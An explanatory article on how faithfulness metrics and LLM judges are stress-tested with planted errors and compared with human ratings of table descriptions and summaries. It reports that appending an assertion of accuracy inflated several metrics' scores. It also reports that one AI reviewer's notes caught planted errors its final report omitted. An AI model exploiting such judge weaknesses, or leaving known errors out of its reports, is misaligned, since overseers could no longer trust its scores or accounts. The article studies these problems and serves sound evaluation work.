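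| Negation | BLEU stayed above 0.8 | Stayed above 0.8 | Expected: no change | No evidence |
| Names exchanged within a text | ROUGE fell steadily | Fell steadily | Expected: no change | No evidence |
| Logic reversed, such as "more" to "less" | No evidence | No evidence | Expected: no change | 65% accurate |
| End of a summary missing | ROUGE failed | F-score failed | Expected: coverage falls | Expected: little change |
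| Extra fact | No evidence | No evidence | Expected: more entities missing from the reference | No evidence |
| Sentences in the wrong order | ROUGE-2 fell slightly | Fell steadily | Expected: no change | No evidence |
| Wrong side or negation in a CT report | Fell more than BERTScore | Fell 0.02 | F1-RadGraph, which also compares relations, fell 0.40 | No evidence |

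## Trained fact-checkers and language-model judges

In R2D2's test, no metric responded more strongly to a wrong name than NLI-Acc, but its classifier, Table-BERT, is weak by later standards. It was right about only 65.1% of the statements in TabFact, the dataset it learned from, where guessing would get about half of them right. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios*, compared it with two newer classifiers and two LLM judges:

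| Metric | Accuracy on TabFact (%) | Correlation with human ratings of systems |
|---|---|---|
| SP-Acc | 63.5 | 0.458 |
| NLI-Acc (Table-BERT) | 65.1 | 0.526 |
| TAPAS-Acc | 81.0 | 0.705 |
| TAPEX-Acc | 84.2 | 0.804 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 78.0 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 80.9 | 0.816 |

TAPAS and TAPEX both train on many tables before training on TabFact, and TAPEX also learns to predict the results of database queries. The prompt for the GPT judges contains two worked examples and an instruction to reason before giving a verdict.

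The correlations compare each system's average score on LogicNLG with its average human rating for faithfulness, across only eight systems. The 95% confidence intervals are therefore wide, from about 0.26 to 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge and from −0.28 to 0.90 for NLI-Acc, and the difference between GPT-4 and TAPEX is meaningless. Recalculating the correlations from the averages that Zhao and colleagues print for the same eight systems gives different values: about 0.78 for TAPAS-Acc, 0.71 for TAPEX-Acc and −0.02 for NLI-Acc. The published correlations may be based on only the sentences that people rated.

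The averages also show that NLI-Acc passed more sentences than people did from all four systems fine-tuned for the task. For example, it passed 86.2% of the sentences from R2D2, while people accepted 72%. Zhao and colleagues call NLI-Acc "overly positive about the predictions", citing *PLoG* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2022), a paper on training table-to-text systems to reason more reliably. However, NLI-Acc passed fewer sentences than people did from LLaMA 2, a general language model from Meta. With one kind of prompt, it passed 52.4% of LLaMA 2's sentences, while people accepted 79%.

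### Learning from rewritten sentences

TAPAS and TAPEX were both at least as accurate as the GPT-4 judge on TabFact, but their published correlations with human ratings were lower. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the classifiers had overfitted to TabFact, whose false statements were made by rewriting true ones. A classifier trained on such pairs can learn the rewriters' habits. If they often added "never" or changed "most" to "least", for example, the classifier could mark down sentences containing "never" or "least" without checking the table. That would improve its accuracy on TabFact but wouldn't help it detect errors in sentences that a system writes from scratch.

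Planting an error also means rewriting a true sentence, so a classifier with this fault could score too well on a test like R2D2's. Swapping names within a column leaves fewer clues than changing "more" to "less", but a new name can still look out of place. A simple check is to run the classifier with an empty table or the wrong one. If it still distinguishes the originals from the altered copies, it is relying on the wording.

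The 2023 correlations are too uncertain to prove overfitting, but a later result is consistent with it. *FreshTab* tested table descriptions on Wikipedia tables from February to May 2025. TAPAS and TAPEX scores correlated with human annotations at only 0.12 and 0.11, compared with 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B as a judge. It is unclear which scores were used to calculate these figures, so they may not be comparable with the 2023 correlations between systems. With one style of prompt, TAPAS's score for Google's Gemma 3 fell from 89.8 on older tables to 77.4 on new ones with the same mix of topics, although annotators marked fewer errors on the new tables. A manual inspection suggested that TAPEX works better on simple statements than on ones that require counting or comparing.

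LLM judges don't always beat classifiers. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of hotel descriptions, NLI scores and simple statistics correlated moderately with human ratings of faithfulness, but LLM judges were unreliable. The crowdworkers' annotations used to check the judges were poor, which weakens that comparison. *Faithful by Design* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.30 between an NLI score and human ratings of 51 clinical-trial summaries. The correlation was weakest for unsupported claims, probably because a plausible addition may not contradict the source.

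*From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) has a language model translate each statement into a Python function, then runs the function on the table instead of asking the model for a verdict. The idea is the same as SP-Acc's, but the translator is much better. The program would reliably reject "Sargon I reigned longer than Naram-Sin" if the model translated the sentence correctly.

### Fact-checkers for summaries

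Summaries have their own trained fact-checkers, and Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether these react to facts or to the surface of the text. They chose six metrics:

- QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers from the summary and the source.
- SummaC-Conv applies an NLI model to pairs of sentences from the two texts.
- UniEval puts yes-or-no questions to a trained model.
- AlignScore uses a model trained on several related tasks, including NLI.
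- MiniCheck uses a model trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims.
- ChatGPT-DA prompts GPT-4o-mini to give a score.

For their first test, they trained a small classifier to predict human verdicts from surface features alone, such as shared word pairs, shared names and the summary's length relative to the source. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier was confidently right about it and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six metrics had a lower AUC on the hard summaries. Some of that drop would occur even with a perfect metric, because summaries that annotators mislabelled will tend to fall into the hard group.

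Their comparison of human corrections with harmless edits by GPT-4 is stronger evidence. Seven of the eight kinds of harmless edit reworded the text, for example by paraphrasing, simplifying sentences or reordering them. The eighth added an irrelevant sentence from the source. The human corrections barely changed QuestEval's scores. All the metrics except QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA gave disproportionately high scores to versions with the irrelevant sentence, and in many cases adding it raised the score as much as a real correction did.

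Averaging over sentences could help explain that last result. In a summary with one true and one false sentence, half of the sentences are supported. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence raises the share to two thirds without removing the error. The lowest sentence score is therefore more useful than the average for checking whether a summary contains any error.

Empty phrases also raised the scores, which averaging doesn't explain. When Ramprasad and Wallace appended "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary was accurate, scores from SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck typically rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as they did after a factual correction. In one hand-picked example, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a sentence about the UK release date of the PlayStation 4 and 0.76 to the same sentence followed by such an assertion. The added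 phrases hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores, and it consistently rated the corrected summaries higher.

### When the judge already knows the answer

GPT-4o-mini had a different weakness, sometimes scoring a summary higher for being true than for matching the article. It was tested on Wikipedia articles in which a fact had been changed, each with one summary that matched the altered article and one that gave the real fact and was therefore unfaithful. It scored the unfaithful summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate. Its scores also separated supported from unsupported summaries less clearly when the article contradicted common knowledge.

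A judge's memory can help or hurt it in planted-error tests. If the experimenter alters a famous fact in the summary, the judge may recognise the error from memory without reading the source. A strong model may know that Joshua Jackson didn't voice Pacey Witter in The Simpsons, so catching that error would show little about its ability to read a table. If the experimenter alters the table instead, as in the XQDT test, the judge may miss the error because the text still matches what it remembers. Replacing all the names in the table and text with invented ones before planting the error would avoid both problems.

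### Long documents

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, applied seven similar edits to summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. The sources averaged from 5,200 to 16,341 tokens, too long for most of the metrics to read at once. For each summary sentence $s_j$, the program therefore finds the $K$ most similar sentences in the source, adds $w$ neighbouring sentences on each side, and keeps the best score:

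$$\text{score}(s_j) = \max_{k\in\{1,\dots,K\}} \mathcal{M}\bigl(s_j,\, d_{j,k}^{(w)}\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the metric and $d_{j,k}^{(w)}$ is the $k$-th passage. The summary's score is the average over its sentences. MiniCheck is an exception because the version used here can read a whole document.

GPT-4o made the edits, with instructions to keep all the information and the original meaning. These are the average scores for summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights:

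| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Reworded with negations | Irrelevant source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Paraphrasing barely changed MiniCheck and UniEval scores, but negations that kept the meaning cut them by about half. On the stories, UniEval fell from 0.68 to 0.32 and MiniCheck from 0.56 to 0.30. Nobody checked GPT-4o's rewrites by hand, so some of the negated ones may be false. But Ramprasad and Wallace also found that harmless negations in short summaries lowered the scores of the same two metrics. In one of their examples, a sentence saying that the author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day was rewritten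 to say that the author "did not realize" it was not.

A test that plants errors by negating sentences could therefore give both metrics too much credit, since their scores may fall for any negation, even in a true sentence. The control needs to be a true sentence with as many negations as the false one. For "Sargon never succeeded Ikunum", it could be "Sargon never failed to succeed Ikunum" or, less awkwardly, "It was not Naram-Sin but Sargon who succeeded Ikunum".

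A metric's settings can change its scores more than the edits do. Adding two neighbouring sentences on each side of the retrieved ones raised AlignScore's average for the unaltered legal summaries from 0.36 to 0.64. With a fixed pass mark of 0.5, a typical summary would fail without the added sentences and pass with them. Mujahid and colleagues planted no errors, so these results measure false alarms and instability but not whether the metrics would detect a wrong fact in a long document.

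### A wrong answer with matching steps

An LLM judge's verdict can depend on whether it checks the reasoning or just the conclusion. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) designed a test to help distinguish the two. They audited a metric that counts a solution to a maths problem only if the answer is right and a judge approves the reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions from five problem sets in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and used a program to make four damaged copies of each.

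Suppose that a solution says "12 × 7 = 84, and 84 + 5 = 89, so the answer is 89". The versions might be:

- **Unedited:** the original solution.
- **Intermediate number:** "12 × 7 = 85, and 84 + 5 = 89, so the answer is 89".
- **Truncated:** the last quarter of the reasoning is missing, but the correct answer follows.
- **Wrong final answer:** "12 × 7 = 84, and 84 + 5 = 89, so the answer is 98".
- **Consistent wrong answer:** "12 × 7 = 84, and 84 + 5 = 98, so the answer is 98".

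A judge can reject the plain wrong answer by noticing that 98 doesn't match the 89 before it. The consistent version removes that mismatch, so the judge has to check the addition or solve the problem itself. A judge that checks each step should reject the consistent version at least as often as the plain one, because the consistent version contains more errors.

Each judge voted three times on every version. The table gives the percentage of solutions that did not get more approvals than rejections. The original metric uses R1-distill, a small model, as its judge.

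| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited (false alarms) | 7.1 | 2.2 | 9.9 |
| Intermediate number | 6.9 | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| Truncated | 14.9 | 7.9 | 13.3 |
| Wrong final answer | 81.9 | 65.7 | 29.4 |
| Consistent wrong answer | 75.4 | 45.8 | 38.2 |

None of the judges rejected solutions with a wrong intermediate number more often than clean ones. Qwen3.6's detection rate fell by 20 points when the steps agreed with the wrong answer, so it was partly relying on contradictions between the steps and the answer. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that agreement between the two mainly determines the verdicts of both larger judges. That fits Qwen3.6 better than V4-Flash, which still rejected three quarters of the wrong answers when the steps agreed with them. V4-Flash may have solved many of the problems itself and compared answers, which would also explain why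 it ignored errors that didn't change the answer.

The intermediate errors may have been too minor to count. Most solutions were thousands of tokens long, nobody checked whether the altered number affected later steps, and a lenient reader could treat it as a typo. But the judges were instructed to look for calculation errors even when the final answer was right. The judges were also open-weight models below the top tier, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models. Taşaltı and colleagues cite a similar study by Sun and colleagues, in which leading models rated as flawless up to half of the solutions that had invalid reasoning but a valid answer.

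The same distinction applies to summaries, where a contradiction within the text can also reveal the error, as in the Declaration of Independence example. Testing the judge on two versions of a summary, one with the error in a single place and one with it throughout, would show how much the judge relies on such contradictions.

### Wrong facts and invented ones

Other recent tests of judges use tasks closer to summarizing and describing tables. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted errors in the documents that language models used to answer questions. When an answer repeated the planted error, judges from the GPT, Grok and Gemini families flagged it 84.6% of the time (1,025 of 1,212 verdicts). They also flagged 209 answers that had avoided the error, but 176 of these had pointed out a conflict in the material or declined to answer. The judges were about equally accurate on answers from their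 own model family and from other families.

Detection rates were similar for answers to database questions, but false alarms were much more common. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each, in such answers. For errors in the query, a model rewrote the answer to fit the wrong result, so the text and the data agreed. Checks that relied on an LLM judge withheld 70% to 90% of the wrong answers, but the system already withheld about a third to two-fifths of the unaltered ones. Simple rule-based checks caught every error of the kinds they covered.

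Judges are much worse at noticing plausible additions. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, used two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, to check texts written from sets of facts. These were natural errors, which a person had marked in 220 texts:

| Kind of error | Marked by people | Found by DeepSeek | Found by GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
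| Contradiction or garbled name | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Text with a missing fact, older system | 11 | 10 | 9 |

The annotators also found 12 unsupported additions, and the judges flagged only one of them. The exact rates are uncertain because the numbers are so small, and the person who settled disagreements could see the judges' explanations. Still, the gap between the judges' detection rates for contradictions and additions is too large to be an accident of a few cases. GPT-5.1's low score for extra facts in the XQDT test may reflect the same weakness.

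*trajectory-judge* (2026) appended an invented sentence to replies from a customer-service agent, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that does not appear in the record. A judge with 14 billion parameters flagged half of the altered replies, but it also flagged about a third of the clean ones, so the invented sentence raised the rate by only 16 percentage points. For another judge, which could see every step the agent had taken, the rise was 18 points. This second judge caught an invented apology involving a voucher all eight times but caught the other three invented sentences only once in 42 attempts, so a test using only the voucher sentence would have shown perfect detection.

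Reviewing a whole paper is harder than checking one sentence against a table, because the judge also has to find the relevant claim among hundreds and then decide that it belongs in the review. In *ProReviewer* (2026), language models reviewed 115 research papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The reviewing systems mentioned between 15% and 27% of the errors. ProReviewer's working notes mentioned some of the planted errors that its final report left out.

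These results suggest that a current judge of table descriptions will usually notice when "Erishum I" replaces "Puzur-Ashur II", because the table gives a different name, but is much more likely to accept "Sargon, a popular ruler, was the son and successor of Ikunum". A test that plants only wrong names would not reveal this weakness.

### Evidence, scoring and votes

The information in the prompt can greatly change a judge's results. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges detect when an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. When the prompt included both standards, GPT-5.5 caught 46 of 48 such errors, Gemini 43 and Claude 38. In a pilot that provided only the citation, Gemini flagged all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for only 11.

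Counting every objection as a detection also exaggerates false alarms. Gemini objected to 22 of 48 correct answers (46%) and Claude to 19 (40%), but neither wrongly called a citation outdated, so both had a false-alarm rate of zero if only complaints about the citation's validity count. A planted-error test should ask the judge to name the incorrect fact and count a success only if it names the planted error.

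Giving the judge the correct answer can help it catch errors. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) found that the response being checked could sway Claude Sonnet 3.7 into overlooking misread table cells, so the experimenters added the right answer to the prompt. This is reasonable for measuring how often a system misreads tables, but in a planted-error test it reveals much of what the judge is supposed to find.

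A judge is also worth testing on text that must be faithful. *SAUCE* (2026) reports that FineSurE, a judge-based metric, gave reference summaries less than a perfect faithfulness score when it compared them with key facts extracted from those same summaries. This shows that FineSurE's score on error-free text has to be measured, not assumed to be 100. *SAUCE* goes too far in treating the result as proof that LLM judges are inherently unreliable, since the fault may lie in how FineSurE extracts or matches the facts.

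Repeated votes show how stable a judge is. In the maths audit, three votes on the same unedited solution disagreed 22% of the time for R1-distill, 7% for V4-Flash and 2% for Qwen3.6. Requiring all three votes to approve raised Qwen3.6's detection of wrong final answers from 66% to 92%, but also raised its false alarms from 2% to 19%. No voting rule helped with the intermediate errors, probably because each vote missed them for the same reason.

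Each of these votes used an average of 3,500 tokens with V4-Flash and 7,900 with R1-distill, including reasoning, so three votes on one solution used roughly 10,000 to 24,000. At V4-Flash's rate, scoring FeTaQA's 2,003 references and an altered copy of each would take about 14 million output tokens with one vote and 42 million with three. These estimates are probably too high, since single sentences should need less reasoning than competition maths. Setting a low token limit to save money can distort the results. Another judge in the maths study, Gemma 4, hit its limit on 33% to 54% of its judgments of one family's solutions, usually without giving a verdict.

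The effect of the instructions' wording is less clear. Taşaltı and colleagues kept the original metric's prompt, adding only two remarks about language for the Turkish and Portuguese problems. Priyanka and colleagues gave both judges the same questions, but DeepSeek found a faithfulness error in 17.5% of one system's texts and GLM in 12.1%. Detection rates therefore apply to a particular model, prompt and scoring rule, and anyone who changes one of these should repeat the test on both clean and altered texts.

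## Whether planted errors predict performance on real output

A planted-error test helps in choosing a metric only if metrics that catch planted errors also catch the errors that systems make. The R2D2 experiments allow a direct check because Nan and colleagues scored systems with NLI-Acc and also had people rate the same systems' output.

Three evaluators judged 200 examples from each of three datasets. For each example, they saw the input, the reference, and two generated sentences, one from T5 with ordinary training and one from T5 with R2D2 training. A sentence counted as faithful if the input supported every fact in it and, where there was a question, it contained only the facts needed for the answer. On FeTaQA, the evaluators judged 61.33% of the ordinary system's sentences and 68.67% of R2D2's to be faithful. These percentages correspond to 368 and 412 of 600 individual verdicts, so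 they are probably averages over the three evaluators, not majority votes.

### Correcting NLI-Acc for its mistakes

The two systems had NLI-Acc scores of 74.79 and 77.93. By the error rates from the planted-error test, a system should score about $36.2 + 50.0f$ if a share $f$ of its sentences is faithful. Solving this for $f$, with the exact pass rates for the references (86.17%) and the altered copies (36.20%), gives

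$$f = \frac{\text{NLI-Acc} - 36.20}{86.17 - 36.20}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and estimates how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. Nan and colleagues did not apply it, but their published figures are enough to do so:

$$\frac{74.79-36.20}{49.97} \approx 77\%, \qquad \frac{77.93-36.20}{49.97} \approx 84\%.$$

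The corrected scores put R2D2 ahead by 6.3 percentage points, close to the evaluators' 7.3. But both corrected scores are about 15 points higher than the evaluators' figures.

The evaluators' figures and the corrected ones may agree on the gain partly by chance. If the two systems' sentences are treated as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval is about −2 to 17 points for the evaluators' gain and about 1 to 12 for the corrected gain. Sampling error is much less likely to explain the 15-point difference in level, which is nearly four standard errors. The margins of error are about 7 points for the evaluators' figures and 5 for the corrected ones.

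### Why the levels disagree

Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. The classifier passed 36% of the planted errors. If it still passed 86% of faithful sentences on real output, the evaluators' figures imply that it passed 57% of the ordinary system's unfaithful answers and 60% of R2D2's.

The evaluators also applied a stricter standard than NLI-Acc, which ignores the question. Some answers they marked unfaithful may have been accurate but included something the question didn't ask for. If such answers made up 41% of the ordinary system's unfaithful answers and 47% of R2D2's, and the classifier passed them as often as it passes references, the two sets of figures would agree even if real errors were no harder to detect than planted ones. Those shares are large but possible. About a quarter of the entities in each system's answers were in the table but not in the reference,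 which could mean wrong facts or unnecessary ones.

A third possibility is that the classifier accepts faithful machine-written sentences more readily than human-written references, perhaps because their wording is closer to the table's. If it passed 95% of the faithful machine-written sentences, the corrected shares would be 66% and 71%, within five points of the evaluators' figures. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the classifier's verdict with the evaluators' on each of the 200 examples, which the published totals don't allow.

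Comparing two systems also assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates on both. This may not hold after R2D2 training, which teaches a system to avoid wrong entities, the kind of error planted in the test. The errors that remain are therefore more likely to be of other kinds. If the classifier misses those more often, NLI-Acc will rise without any gain in faithfulness. With 39% of the sentences unfaithful, an 8-point increase in the share of unfaithful sentences that the classifier accepts as faithful would produce the whole 3.1-point gain.

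Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using one set of judge error rates for two systems can badly bias a comparison if the judge's error rates differ between them. The bias grows in proportion to $1/J$, where Youden's $J$ is the difference between the pass rates for correct and incorrect items (about 0.50 for NLI-Acc on FeTaQA). In Fiedler's case study with biology questions, $J$ differed by about 0.3 between two models' answers, and a comparison with shared error rates confidently favoured the weaker model.

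### The correction on other datasets

Nan and colleagues planted errors only in FeTaQA, and their results for the other two datasets show what happens when someone borrows its error rates:

| Dataset | Training | NLI-Acc | Corrected with FeTaQA's rates (%) | Accepted by evaluators (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeTaQA | Ordinary | 74.79 | 77 | 61 |
| FeTaQA | R2D2 | 77.93 | 84 | 69 |
| ToTTo | Ordinary | 90.29 | 108 | 81 |
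| ToTTo | R2D2 | 91.27 | 110 | 83 |
| LogicNLG | Ordinary | 84.11 | 96 | 41 |
| LogicNLG | R2D2 | 85.57 | 99 | 41 |

A share of 108% is impossible, so the classifier must behave differently on ToTTo. ToTTo systems describe only a few highlighted cells, and their sentences may be easier to confirm.

The worst case is LogicNLG, which NLI-Acc ranks above FeTaQA and the evaluators rank far below it. The classifier must have passed at least about three quarters of the unfaithful LogicNLG sentences, even if it passed every faithful one. SP-Acc, which runs a program on the table, gave 46.0 and 50.8, much closer to the evaluators' level, but it showed a gain of 4.8 points when the evaluators found a gain of half a point.

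The human figures are uncertain too. When Zhao and colleagues later had people mark LogicNLG sentences as supported or refuted, the raters accepted 72% of R2D2's sentences, compared with 41% in the original evaluation. TAPEX-Acc, the more accurate classifier, accepted 61.0%. A sample of 200 sentences has a margin of error of about 7 points, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain the 31-point difference. The two groups of raters probably applied different standards, for instance to sentences that were partly right. By the later raters' labels, the classifier accepted at least half of the unfaithful sentences, still well above the 36% for planted errors.

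### How real errors differ

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) compared artificial errors with those made by news summarisation models. Some artificial errors came from rules that swapped names, numbers and pronouns or negated sentences. Others came from the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, which is more likely to contain a mistake than the best output.

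The real errors differed between datasets. On XSum, 60% of the errors by BART, a strong summariser at the time, were extrinsic. On CNN/DailyMail, only 14% of the summaries contained errors, and most of those errors misdescribed an event after the system had shortened or merged sentences. One summary put two boys from Delaware "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", although they were in hospital after a trip there. The rules for planting errors produced almost no intrinsic errors about events except by swapping pronouns.

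Goyal and Durrett trained classifiers on artificial errors. The classifiers were over 90% accurate on new artificial examples, around 75% on real CNN/DailyMail summaries, and between 51% and 54% on real XSum summaries, where guessing gives 50%. A metric that never trained on planted errors would have less of an advantage on them, so its accuracy might drop less on real output. Training on real errors did not transfer well between datasets either. The best classifier trained on 2,000 human-labelled XSum examples was 78.7% accurate on XSum, but none of the classifiers trained this way did better than 55.9% on CNN/DailyMail. A human-labelled sample therefore has to come from the task the metric is meant for.

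Errors that a language model writes on request can also be too easy to detect. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, report that a fine-tuned detector had an F-score of 99.6% on HaluEval, where a model had been told to give false answers, but only 66% to 69% on two datasets where models had made mistakes without being asked. Other differences between the datasets may explain part of this gap. Half of the HaluEval answers are false, compared with 29% and 35% in the other two, which makes a high F-score easier to reach. HaluEval's source passages are also much shorter.

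Because of differences like these, Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, treat a detector's score as a joint measurement of the detector and the benchmark. They sort benchmarks by whether the errors occurred naturally, were deliberately provoked, or were constructed.

### Evidence from basketball reports

For data-to-text generation, the most detailed evidence comes from Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*. Three annotators marked the errors in 90 basketball reports of about 300 words each, which three neural systems had written from game statistics. The annotators checked the reports against what happened in the games, so they marked factual errors, which are mostly but not always unfaithful to the statistics. The systems averaged between 17 and 24 errors per report.

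Other research teams then submitted metrics for a test on 30 of the reports. The best fully automatic metric found these shares of the errors:

| Kind of error | Found (%) |
|---|---|
| Wrong number | 78 |
| Wrong name | 75 |
| Wrong word | 51 |
| Misleading in context | 0 |
| Claim that annotators could not check | 0 |

"Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" is an example of misleading context when it appears in a passage about the Grizzlies, because Thomas scored those points for the other team. The test contained 622 errors, including 84 that none of the three automatic metrics found. Only 27 of those 84 were simple mistakes in names or figures, and another 26 involved comparisons between the two teams. In 14 cases the report called someone the "only other" player to reach a total, and checking that requires looking at everyone's score.

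Real errors don't always have a single correction, either. Suppose a report says "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had six rebounds", but these are Solomon Hill's figures. The sentence could be counted as having one wrong name or two wrong numbers. Planted errors don't have this ambiguity because the experimenter knows the original sentence.

Thomson and colleagues also planted errors, putting 355 in 40 human-written reports to keep the annotators alert, but they did not run the metrics on them. Their rules swapped players and places for others of the same kind, shifted numbers, and replaced words with their opposites. These are mostly the kinds of errors that the best metric found most easily in real reports, and none was meant to mislead through context. At least two annotators caught 94% of the planted errors. The annotators also found 63 errors that the writers had made themselves, so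 some of these reports would have been poor references for testing metrics.

The mix of errors changes as systems improve. The system with the most errors averaged 10.3 wrong numbers and 0.2 misleading contexts per report, while the one with the fewest averaged 4.7 and 1.1. If the best metric's detection rate for each kind of error stayed the same, it would find about 66% of the first system's errors but only 60% of the second's. It would therefore make the better system look better than it is.

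### What planting can still establish

Good systems make few errors, and finding them takes a lot of reading. For *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of false statements in peer reviews, two experts read 1,161 real reviews and found 20. If a detector caught 15 of those 20, its true detection rate could be from about 53% to 89%. *OptArgus* (2026), which tests error detection in optimisation models written by AI, combines planted errors with expert labels on natural output. Its natural set leaves out stronger models such as GPT-5.4 because they would have made too few mistakes on the 484 problems to be informative. Planting provides hundreds of errors of a chosen kind, with known labels and little effort, however good the systems are.

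Metrics that fail on planted errors also tend to fail on real output. This was true of the news metrics that Gabriel and colleagues tested. In the CT-report tests by Sharma and colleagues, BERTScore reacted least to planted errors and agreed with experts less than the two most sensitive metrics did.

Two studies from late 2026 compared planted errors with real ones directly. *DataTrace* (2026) tested how often AI agents find the root cause of a fault in a data pipeline:

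| Model | Planted faults (%) | Real incidents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43 | 70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 45 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11 | 10 |

The three models rank in the same order on the planted faults as on the real incidents, though this would happen by chance one time in six. Their scores differ greatly between the two sets, and the two better models did worse on the planted faults. The real incidents were almost all logic errors that caused no visible failure, while the planted set covered a much wider range of faults. There were only ten real incidents, and each model attempted them twice.

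In the other study, *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, the judge-based checks withheld 70% to 90% of the answers with planted errors. But on the system's own right and wrong answers to 1,534 questions, the full confidence score had an AUC of only 62.4%. The two figures measure different things, but a plausible reason for the contrast is that the experimenters planted the failures that the checks had been built to catch. The system's own serious mistakes were more often valid queries that answered a slightly different question, which no check was designed to detect.

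### Combining planted errors with human labels

Planted errors are best for ruling out metrics, while labels on current output are best for estimating how faithful a system is. A test could use both as follows.

1. **Plant errors first.** Drop any metric that can't tell an important kind of error from a harmless edit. Keep the number of errors per text realistic. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), for example, spreads twelve errors over three copies of each paper and keeps a clean fourth copy to measure false alarms.
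2. **Label real output.** Draw the same 200 or more inputs at random for every system. Two people who can't see the metric's scores judge each output, and a third settles disagreements. They record separately whether the table supports the sentence and whether it answers the question, since the FeTaQA figures can't be explained without that distinction.
3. **Compare the two detection rates.** If the metric catches 64% of planted errors but 40% of real ones, look at what it missed, and plant more errors of those kinds.
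4. **Estimate each system's faithful share from its own labels.** The metric's scores on the unlabelled output can then make the estimate more precise.

To save labelling time in the second step, Chen and colleagues selected questions on which a model's answer had a very low ROUGE score against the correct answer, because such answers are more likely to be wrong. This selection would distort a test of ROUGE or similar metrics, and the sample's error rate is not the system's normal error rate.

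For the fourth step, ignoring a weak classifier gives a more precise estimate than measuring its error rates on the labelled output and putting them into the correction formula. At NLI-Acc's error rates, 200 labels would give a corrected estimate with a standard error of about 6 points, compared with 3.4 points from counting the faithful sentences among the 200. A result by Lee and colleagues implies that a classifier equally accurate on right and wrong items must be at least 85% accurate before the correction can do better than counting.

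A classifier can reach that level on an easier task. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two review comments made a similar point. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 87% of the similar pairs and 97% of the others, and the study used these rates to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs in which both comments came from people, so the correction assumes the same rates for those pairs, which the paper calls "plausible but untested".

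Fiedler finds that another estimator, PPI++, is more robust when the classifier is weak. It starts from the human labels and adjusts them slightly:

$$\hat{f} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the share of labelled sentences that people accepted, and the two $\hat{p}$ terms are the metric's pass rates on all the output and on the labelled part. The weight $\lambda$ is larger when the metric agrees better with the labels. Suppose people accept 61% of the labelled sentences, while the metric passes 72% of those and 75% of all the output. The labelled sample was probably a little worse than average, so with $\lambda = 0.4$ the estimate rises to 62.2%.

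How much this helps depends on how well the classifier detects real errors. If NLI-Acc wrongly passes 57% of them, as the FeTaQA evaluators' figures suggest, its outputs would add about as much precision as 25 more labels. Someone who already has 200 labels might reasonably label 25 more sentences instead of using the classifier.
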